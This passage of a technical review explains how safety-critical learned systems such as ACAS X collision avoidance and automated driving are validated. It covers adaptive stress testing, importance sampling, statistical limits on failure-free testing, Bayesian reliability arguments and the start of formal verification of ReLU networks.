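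For example, suppose two aircraft will pass each other after three ten-second steps. Aircraft A is flying level, with B 600 feet above it. In each step B stays level (probability 0.895), descends 300 feet (0.1) or descends 600 feet (0.005). Once B is within 400 feet of A's height, the avoidance system tells A's pilot to descend. The pilot takes one step to react, then descends 300 feet per step. A gap of less than 100 feet when they pass counts as a failure, and $R_E$ is zero.

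| B's three moves | Gap when they pass | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, level, level | 600 ft | 0.72 | −600.3 |
| Down 300, down 300, level | 300 ft | 0.0090 | −304.7 |
| Level, down 300, down 300 | 0 ft | 0.0090 | −4.7 |
| Level, level, down 600 | 0 ft | 0.0040 | −5.5 |

Two descents of 300 feet are harmless if they come early, because the alert leaves the pilot time to react, but they cause a failure if they come one step later. The search would converge on the late descents, which are about twice as likely as a sudden dive of 600 feet. But eight of the 27 possible paths end in failure, with a combined probability of about 2%, and the most likely one accounts for less than half of that probability.

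### Stress-testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied AST to prototypes of ACAS Xa, the airliner version, while the FAA was still developing it. ACAS Xa uses its decision table directly instead of a neural network, but AST does not use the internal workings of the system it tests. The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program that hid its internal state. The searcher chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of disturbances. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the list of seeds so far can be used in place of the hidden state.

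Most starting positions came from a statistical model of US air traffic built from radar data. The simulated pilots always obeyed the system, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after later ones, but the searcher otherwise controlled how they flew. A near mid-air collision was any encounter in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

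The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so an advisory to climb took effect when the aircraft receiving it was already below the other. Others occurred only when a pilot turned unusually fast or manoeuvred hard against the advice before following it. Random simulation found no near-collisions in the same time on a laptop.

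Of 100 encounters between three aircraft, 25 contained a near-collision. All the encounters started from an artificial arrangement in which the aircraft headed for the same point. In some of the near-collisions, every aircraft received the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. This happened because the systems coordinate in pairs, and with three aircraft the pairwise messages can conflict.

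For the comparison with TCAS II, the team ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the searcher for making one system fail while the other succeeded. The team searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

| Outcome | Paths found | Separate starting encounters |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS succeeds | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X succeeds | 39 | 22 |

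The number of starting encounters is a better guide than the number of paths, because paths with the same start can be nearly identical. The ACAS X failures happened because the system waits longer than TCAS before alerting, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to react when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. TCAS tended to fail by reversing its advice.

Lee and colleagues reported these findings to the ACAS X developers, who, like the TCAS developers, were already working on the three-aircraft problem. The designers could have addressed the sudden manoeuvres by making ACAS X intervene earlier, but every pilot would then have received more alerts, and Lee and colleagues thought the manoeuvres too rare to justify many of them. RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. The evidence for its overall safety came from large sets of simulated encounters,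 in which it reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, and AST helped explain some of the remaining risk.

### A commercial driving system

Researchers have since used AST on cars and, in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), on ships. Until recently, most tests on cars used simple academic planners that crash fairly easily. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested a commercial self-driving truck system made by Torc Robotics, which supported the work. In the test, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the searcher added errors to the truck's estimate of its position.

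Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. AST caused a collision in about 95% of 300 runs. A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), trains a generative model on the error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, samples new sequences from it and repeats the process. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Based on the truck's peak braking capability, the researchers classed four as unavoidable and five as failures of the planner.

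DiFS found collisions that were more varied than AST's and far more probable under the noise model, although it looks much worse on these numbers. AST mostly repeated one pattern, which included some early errors that weren't needed to cause the collision. AST is designed to find the most likely failure, but in practice it is not guaranteed to find it.

### From provoked failures to a rate

The figure of 95% describes the search, not the truck. To estimate how often a system would fail in ordinary use, researchers use importance sampling. They make dangerous events more common in the simulation, then give each failure less weight to compensate:

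$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, $P$ is the probability of the run's events in real use, and $q$ is their probability in the altered simulation.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash per million trips, so ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen on half of all trips, 10,000 trips give about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is also one crash per million trips, but it takes only 1/5,000 as many trips to compute.

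This works only if the altered simulation can produce every kind of failure. If pedestrians cause as many crashes as cut-ins but never appear in the simulation, the estimate stays at one in a million when the true rate is two in a million. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) compares methods on a mathematical example with three separate failure regions. One method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. Detecting the bias required running 100 million ordinary samples to find the right answer, which is the work importance sampling is meant to avoid.

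$P$ also has to be right. If dangerous cut-ins happen once in 1,000 trips, ten times as often as $P$ assumes, the crash rate is ten times the estimate, however many trips the computer simulates. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives a guarantee on how far an estimate from a limited number of samples may be from the true failure probability. The guarantee covers sampling error but not errors in $P$.

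### Accelerated driving tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance sampling on a much larger scale in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated traffic to be dangerous at well-chosen moments. Most vehicles drove like recorded human drivers, but occasionally one made a hostile move with a learned probability. The formula above corrects the crash rate for these moves.

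Such training is difficult because almost nothing in normal traffic affects whether a crash happens, so the learning program receives mostly noise. Feng and colleagues deleted the moments when no manoeuvre would make much difference and joined up the rest, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one task. They call the method dense reinforcement learning because the remaining data contain more information per step.

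To measure the speed-up, they counted the tests needed before the half-width of the confidence interval fell to 30% of the estimated crash rate:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
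| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The result for the two-lane highway is the most convincing, because the team checked it against 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic, in which the car crashed about 37 times. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often per episode in the trained traffic, but after weighting, the crash rates from the two kinds of traffic agreed within the precision of the estimates, both overall and for each type of crash.

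On the tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles, whose positions it received by radio. The speed-up of over 100,000 in these tests is not comparable with the others. The researchers switched to simplified traffic models for them because even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university group. The comparison figure of 25 million laps must also be a calculation, since nobody could have driven that many. A speed-up of about a thousand to two thousand is a fairer summary of the method. That range excludes the computing needed to train the traffic, although the same trained traffic worked on a second simulated car without further training.

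The study varied road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather. Its crash rates therefore mainly reflect how the car responds to other vehicles, and provide little evidence of whether a camera network would have detected them.

### Errors that come in runs

All these methods depend on the disturbance model. Warner and colleagues assumed random sensor errors whose typical size grows with distance, rather than measuring the errors of a real sensor. They treated this as the worst that a safety requirement would allow, and argued that any sensor meeting the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

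This is reasonable for the size of the errors but not for their timing. AST adds up a log-probability for each step, which treats errors in successive steps as independent. Glare or a dirty lens can push ten estimates in a row the same way. If each such error has a probability of one in ten, a model of independent errors gives all ten together a probability of one in ten billion. If one patch of glare causes all ten, the true figure could be close to one in ten. A search would rank this failure as far less likely than it is, and importance sampling would give it almost no weight.

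A searcher will also exploit any disturbance that its designers allow. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) found that their searcher learned to create dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and made it stop in the middle of driving. This is a defect only if the operational design domain includes such fog. Experts still have to review the results. Lee and colleagues, for example, judged sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots get an early warning of nearby traffic that the simulator left out.

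### When a search finds nothing

AST found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. A search that finds nothing cannot settle this, though a mathematical proof could for a simple enough model.

The truck study shows how easily a search can miss failures. With one learning rate, a setting that controls how quickly the searcher changes its behaviour, 96% of training runs ended in a collision. With a rate about three times higher, only 3% did, although the truck's software was the same. A developer who tried only an unsuitable setting could honestly report that an advanced search had found few failures. A regulator should therefore ask whether the same search, with the same settings, finds failures deliberately planted in the system.

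Developers also cannot test only the hardest situations and assume that the system will manage easier ones, as engineers often do when testing hardware and real-time systems. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined eight automated driving programs and found that none behaved consistently enough to justify this assumption.

### Learned simulators and generated scenarios

A search treats the network as a black box, so the method stays the same for a larger network, though each run is slower. Simulating the network's inputs is harder. For ACAS X, the simulator has to supply only a few numbers about each aircraft, but for a network that uses a camera, it has to produce images that affect the network as real ones would.

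*WorldOcc* (2026) describes the trade-offs among existing driving simulators. Game engines provide traffic that reacts to the car, but their images are synthetic. Simulators that reconstruct recorded scenes look realistic, but they don't provide traffic that can learn new behaviour. Generative simulators, often called world models, learn from video to predict what the sensors would show next. They can produce realistic scenes that nobody recorded, but many are slow. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports four frames per second for a set of seven cameras, using two graphics processors.

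The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) has built a world model on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The model generates simulated camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers can change the weather or add objects by typing a request, and Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. Waymo argues that such events are almost impossible to capture at scale in reality, and that converting real dashcam footage produces the most realistic simulations. Its announcement has no figures on how well simulated results predict behaviour on the road.

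Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, object that a world model is itself an unverified network. It is trained mostly on ordinary driving, with few emergency swerves, so it may simulate their consequences wrongly. Accuracy on these manoeuvres matters most in a safety test. Of the two driving models they compared, the one with the better-looking video was worse at following the commanded actions. They propose five levels of evidence, from realistic images up to a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes, and would accept a simulator's results as evidence of safety only at the top level.

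Language models can also write the scenarios. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest using them to draft scenarios and tests, with independent tools checking the results wherever correctness can be formally specified. The paper is a research agenda without experimental results. A language model may suggest conditions that the engineers missed, such as furniture falling from a truck. These scenarios can expose failures, but they come without probabilities, so someone would have to estimate how often each situation occurs before a failure could count towards a rate.

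### From simulation to the road

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It can show failures that would not happen in reality, which wastes engineers' time, or miss failures that would, which gives false confidence and is much worse for certification. They cite evidence that failures found in simulation only partly transfer to physical vehicles, and that different simulators give different results for the same driver-assistance system.

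Developers can reply that a simulator only has to be good enough for the decision at hand, and there is some support for this. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) passed real camera frames through its simulator's image processing and compared the driving plans. The endpoints of the four-second plans differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. This is good agreement for comparing two versions of a planner, but it may not be enough for finding rare failures. The planner makes a new plan about twice a second, so if 1% of those decisions differed, they would disagree roughly once a minute.

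Another option is to use simulation to decide what to test in reality. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) notes that simulated failures often do not transfer to the target system. Its method runs a few tests on the target system, learns where the simulation is wrong, and uses the correction to choose the next tests. On driving, object handling and four-legged walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

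Assessment bodies already ask for some physical evidence. The United Nations guidelines for automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, also requires physical checks, but its virtual tests may assume idealised perception, so a good result in them is not evidence that the car's vision network is robust.

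The studies described here provide little evidence on whether failures found in simulation also occur in reality. Warner and colleagues did not examine the gap between simulation and reality. Lee and colleagues assumed noiseless sensors and did not compare their simulated near-collisions with flight tests, which would be dangerous to stage with real aircraft. For driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to run the same scenarios in simulation and reality, and to report how often a system passes in one and fails in the other. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often the system passed, failed or had to disengage.

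## Statistical testing: what failure-free trials can show

A search can find failures, but a regulator also needs to know how rare they are in ordinary use. The most direct evidence is a long series of failure-free trials, chosen at random from the conditions the system will face in service. A short calculation shows how many trials are needed.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help anyone predict the next. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers pick a small probability $\alpha$, usually 5%, and continue until a system this bad would have had only that chance of lasting so long:

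$$(1-p)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At 95% confidence this is about $3/p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A claim of less than one failure in 1,000 landings therefore takes about 3,000 landings without a failure. If each trial is an hour of operation, aviation's tolerated failure rates give these figures:

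| Tolerated rate per hour | Level | Failure-free hours | With one unit | With 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion | A | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

The last column assumes that the 100 units face different conditions, since copies of a network all make the same mistake on the same input.

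The formula does not include the number of weights, so a network of 300 units and one of 300 million need the same number of trials for the same claim, although each trial of the larger one takes more computing. This is probably the best argument for sampling as networks grow. The limits in the table don't depend on network size either, so a claim of one in a billion is as impractical for a tiny network as for a huge one.

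Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means a system worse than the claim would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The phrase is easy to misread as meaning that the system is 95% likely to meet the claim.

The test is also hard for developers to pass. A system that fails exactly as often as the rules allow has only a 5% chance of passing, and it would have to fail about 28 times less often to have a 90% chance. If the testers decide in advance to accept one failure, the required number of trials rises from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$.

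### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to see a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would take 1.14 million years on average when testing one unit, or 114 years when testing 10,000 units at once.

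Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from the improvement so far as developers find and fix faults. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. They extended the trend and found that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Such extrapolation is even harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one failure can change every weight.

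The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second fails about once in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Confirming that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as confirming the reliability of the complete system directly.

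Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They showed that an observer with no prior opinion, after seeing a system run for some time without failing, should give it a 50:50 chance of running for as long again without failing. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must therefore have already seen a billion, or have had good reason to trust the system before the test.

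They objected that nobody could demonstrate that a system met the one-in-a-billion requirement, but they did not think the requirement itself was unreasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure of a given critical system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly show ultra-high reliability.

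A thousand machines, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, could now simulate three billion flight hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation allows far more tests, but point out that the test equipment or the method of checking the outputs may be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a condition that makes the system fail, more simulated hours cannot remove that doubt.

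### The same sum for cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

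That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. The same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, taking about 400 years, to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would support a claim to match human drivers' injury rate. Companies can therefore compare crash and injury rates long before they can compare death rates.

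### Limits on the generalisation gap

Most networks make some errors on their test sets. A generalisation bound, which EASA asks for in objective LM-04, limits how much worse the network may be in use than on the data that its developers have. If testers score each output simply as right or wrong, one of the simplest bounds comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

$$P(\text{true error rate} - \text{test error rate} \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

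The runway data set has 26,396 test images. If they were independent, the margin $\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence would be 0.0075, or about 0.8 percentage points. A network that got 2% of them wrong would probably get less than 2.8% wrong in use. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

If the network made no errors in the test, the failure-free formula would give a much tighter limit on its error rate, about 1 in 9,000. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it must also hold for a network that is wrong half the time, the case where chance affects the test score most. Even at 1 in 9,000, a network processing ten camera images a second, as in the SMIRK braking system, would make an error about every 15 minutes.

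Developers can't apply the same calculation to the training data, because the algorithm chose the weights to fit those examples. One remedy is to require the bound to hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are $N$ possible networks, the chance that at least one has a misleadingly good score is up to $N$ times larger, and the margin becomes

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

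An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. If each is a 32-bit number, there are $N = 2^{416{,}000}$ possible networks, and $\ln N$ is about 288,000. A million training examples would leave a margin of 38 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take 1.4 billion examples. For a network with seven million weights, the same one-point margin would take nearly 800 billion.

The bound is so loose because it has to cover the worst of all those networks, including ones that have only memorised the examples, while training often finds networks that do much better on new data. More refined bounds try to account for this, but the ones EASA's MLEAP project calculated for its larger networks were still too loose to be useful.

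A separate test set avoids the problem because it played no part in choosing the weights. This advantage gradually disappears if developers reuse the test set. Suppose they train 100 networks, test them all on the runway images and keep the best. Setting $N$ to 100 raises the margin only from 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points, but this correction is valid only if they trained all 100 before seeing any results. If they retrain to remove failures that the test revealed, no such simple correction applies.

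### What counts as a separate trial

With camera input, independence is the easiest assumption to violate. If the network handles one frame correctly, it will very probably handle the next, nearly identical one correctly too, so the second frame adds hardly any evidence.

Suppose the 26,396 runway test images came from runs of 200 images each, or about 132 runs. If everything that could make the network fail stayed the same throughout each run, zero failures would support only a claim that the network fails in at most about 1 in 44 runs. Images within a run do differ somewhat, so the evidence is stronger than that but weaker than 26,396 independent trials would provide, and its exact strength cannot be determined from the number of images alone.

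Treating a whole landing or journey as one trial, rather than each frame, is usually safer. It also fits the hazard better, since a single bad frame may do no harm. Even landings may not be independent if they all happened at the same airport in the same week.

Counting inputs instead of hours increases the number of trials, but it tightens the target by the same factor. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for a program that receives ten inputs a second, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight corresponds to a failure probability of about 3 in $10^{15}$ per input.

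### Operational profiles

A failure rate belongs to a network in a particular use. An operational profile states how often each kind of input occurs in that use, and the overall failure rate is an average weighted by it:

$$p = \sum_i (\text{share of use in condition } i) \times (\text{failure rate in condition } i)$$

Suppose a landing aid fails once in 100,000 landings by day and once in 1,000 at night. An airline that makes a tenth of its landings at night would see about 11 failures per 100,000 landings. A cargo operator that uses the same network but makes half its landings at night would see about 50. A test set with the airline's mix of day and night landings would underestimate the cargo operator's failure rate by a factor of more than four.

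If testers report separate results for day and night, anyone can recalculate the total for a new profile, but each condition then needs enough trials of its own. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for night landings takes 3,000 night landings without a failure, and the number of conditions multiplies quickly once sun angle, rain and runway surface are included.

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that testing a program in one environment could not predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between environments. The problem is worse for networks that process images, because the operational profile needs to cover every feature that affects the network, and developers may not know that a certain kind of tyre mark is one of them.

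### Starting from prior confidence

Unlike the failure-free formula, Bayesian inference takes account of what engineers knew before the test. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results arrive. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the details they invent to complete it can determine the answer.

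Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of the assessor's prior belief, such as a 90% chance that the failure rate meets some engineering goal. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how the method updates all of them and gives the worst result.

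Zhao, Salako and colleagues worked out the case of self-driving cars. If the prior confidence in the goal $g$ is $\theta$, the claim is a failure rate below $p$, and the required confidence is $c$, the number of failure-free miles is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

The worst prior puts all the remaining doubt on a failure rate just above $p$, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to distinguish from a good one by testing. In the paper's example, the goal is for the car to be 100 times safer than human drivers, but the claim is only that it is as safe as they are. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to support the claim, compared with the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

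This reduces the testing needed, but the assessor already had most of the final confidence before the test began. For aviation, the same formula still requires impractically long tests. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails less than once in ten billion hours, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in a billion. The test would take 830 million hours, or about 95,000 years. An assessor who started out 94% sure would still need about 24,000 years to reach 95%. The method also gives no support for any failure rate below the original goal, however long the test.

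The prior confidence therefore needs strong evidence to support it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. It is harder to base the confidence on the quality of the development process. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a process has produced $n$ successful products and no failures, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% requires eight earlier products that all met the target, and if the target was ultra-high reliability, nobody could have confirmed that they met it. Learning assurance does not yet have one such product at level A or B.

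When failures occur, the conservative method quickly requires more test miles than the conventional one. In one comparison, Zhao, Salako and colleagues assumed 43 deaths and a claim of performance 20% better than that of human drivers. The conventional calculation required about 5 billion miles, and the conservative one 79 billion.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that a single failure can permanently reduce an assessor's confidence in a safety monitor. The monitor they studied either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes, so it can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the assessor allows for the possibility that a good monitor never misses a danger, then under the worst-case prior, a single miss counts as proof that the monitor is bad, and later successes cannot restore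 the lost confidence.

Confidence can recover, but only slowly, if the assessor has evidence that even the best monitors occasionally make each kind of error. After 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, recovery would take about 10 trillion more correct decisions. An analysis that ignored the type of failure would require roughly a thousandth as many. A company with less detailed records could therefore reach a more favourable conclusion from the same history, even with a method meant to be cautious.

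### When future use differs from the test

The basic version of conservative Bayesian inference still assumes that trials are independent and that conditions don't change. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence at first rose with each failure-free decision and later fell towards zero. A very long run of successes can mean that the monitor is good or that it has been working in easy conditions that happened to last. In the worst case, the second explanation gains weight as the run gets longer.

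The method can handle a known change, though the price depends on the assessor's confidence that the change does no harm. Zhao, Salako and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. The claim is still to be as safe as human drivers, at 95% confidence:

| Confidence that the new city is no more dangerous | Further miles needed there |
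|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The same figures apply if the car keeps driving in the same place and the company installs new software. At 80% confidence, the car needs more miles after the change than it did before. A developer who retrains a network every few months will therefore struggle to accumulate evidence, unless they have a very good argument that each version is at least as safe as the last. Retraining can improve a network's average test score while making it worse in some rare condition, so a higher average is not enough to support that argument.

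### Adding up local robustness

Another approach tries to get more out of each test image. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate two things for each: how often an input from that cell will occur in use, and how often the network gets such an input wrong. The overall failure probability is

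$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $Op_i$ is the cell's share of the operational profile and $\lambda_i$ is its failure rate. To estimate $\lambda_i$, a program draws random points in the cell and counts the wrong answers. This takes little effort because the cells are small enough that all points in a cell should have the same correct label.

This method treats robustness more sensibly than many other measures do, because a failure that an attacker can construct but that almost never occurs in use adds almost nothing to the total. It also checks whether the network's answers are correct, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless.

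Its running example has only two input dimensions, which it divides into 250 by 250 cells. Dividing each pixel of the runway network's 8 by 16 images in the same way would give about $10^{307}$ cells, nearly all of them with no recorded images. For an empty cell, the method takes the correct label from a vote of the network's own answers, so a network that is consistently wrong throughout the cell would score as perfectly reliable. Zhao, Huang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the network does better than chance in every cell, but that is close to what the assessment is meant to test.

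They also estimate the profile from the existing data, and acknowledge that developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of input rather than realistic proportions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the model with practical measures for larger problems and tries it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. It also connects the model to an assurance case, where a reviewer can challenge the quality of the profile and the cell estimates and see where the argument still depends on missing data.

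### A certificate from sampling

Levy and Perl propose a statistical test as a basis for approval. The test takes an image that the network classifies correctly and creates many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or sensor noise. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those scores follow a normal distribution, directly or after a transformation, the test calculates how often a score would be high enough to count as a failure. It repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

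Testers can repeat the procedure automatically whenever the network changes. Its estimates are also close to the exact results on problems small enough to solve exactly. In one check on a language model, it estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than the target of one in a billion in the braking example.

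Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. To support a failure probability of one in a billion at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images, even if the measured failure rate is zero. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The failure-free formula would need only 4.6 billion independent trials for the same probability, so most of the sample size comes from the choice of inequality. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding's inequality is notoriously conservative and suggest looking for better ones.

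The assumption of a normal distribution is a more serious weakness. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand samples can show that the middle of a distribution looks normal, but they provide almost no evidence about its shape that far out, where all the failures of interest are.

The test also starts only from images that the network already gets right, so it measures how often a disturbance spoils a correct answer and leaves out images that the network gets wrong without any disturbance. It would not count the roughly 4% of pedestrians within 80 metres that SMIRK's network alone missed. The target in the braking example is a rate per hour of operation, whereas the test measures a probability per altered image. Comparing them would require a conversion, which the example does not make, and the example does not report a measured failure rate.

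As Levy and Perl say, a certificate becomes invalid if real conditions move materially away from the tested ones. They want an onboard monitor to detect this and trigger a safe response. The certificate then depends on the monitor detecting every important change, even those nobody thought to include in the test.

### Using service experience as the test

Since no test before approval can support the most demanding claims, a regulator could let a system into service gradually and treat its operation as further evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that bases the size of each step on the confidence gained so far, so that few people are exposed while the uncertainty is greatest. Littlewood and Strigini write that a regulator could also openly accept a less strict requirement early in a system's life. They prefer this political decision about acceptable risk to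 claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

Service experience is the only kind of trial that certainly comes from the real operational profile, at least until the profile changes, but the hours a fleet can fly limit what it can show. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. If none of them had a failure of the kind in question and nobody changed the software, the record would support a claim of about one failure per 33 million hours, which is still 30 times higher than one per billion hours.

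## Exhaustive checking and mathematical proof

Tests and service records cover only some of the inputs a network could receive. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. The proof uses the network's weights instead of a count of trials, so if it succeeds, there is no failure rate to estimate within that set. When a system has few enough possible inputs, engineers can get the same assurance by running the network on all of them.

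### How a proof covers a whole range of inputs

A property pairs a set of inputs with a condition on the outputs. For example, one property of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks is that the network advises a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A program called a verifier tries to prove the property by searching for a counterexample, which is an input from the set whose output breaks the condition. The property is proved when the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists.

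A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how this works:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Suppose the developers need $y$ to stay below 0.6 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest value that each unit can take. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5. The smallest $y$ is then 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the upper bound combines $h_1 = 1$, which happens only when $x = 1$, with $h_2 = 0$, which happens only when $x$ is at most 0.5.

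Case splitting removes this slack. A ReLU unit is either active, when it passes its sum on unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes which units are active, the network is an ordinary linear formula. In the example $h_1$ is always active, so only $h_2$ needs two cases:

- **Inactive ($x \le 0.5$):** $y = x$, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- **Active ($x > 0.5$):** $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$.

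The true range of $y$ is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the property holds.

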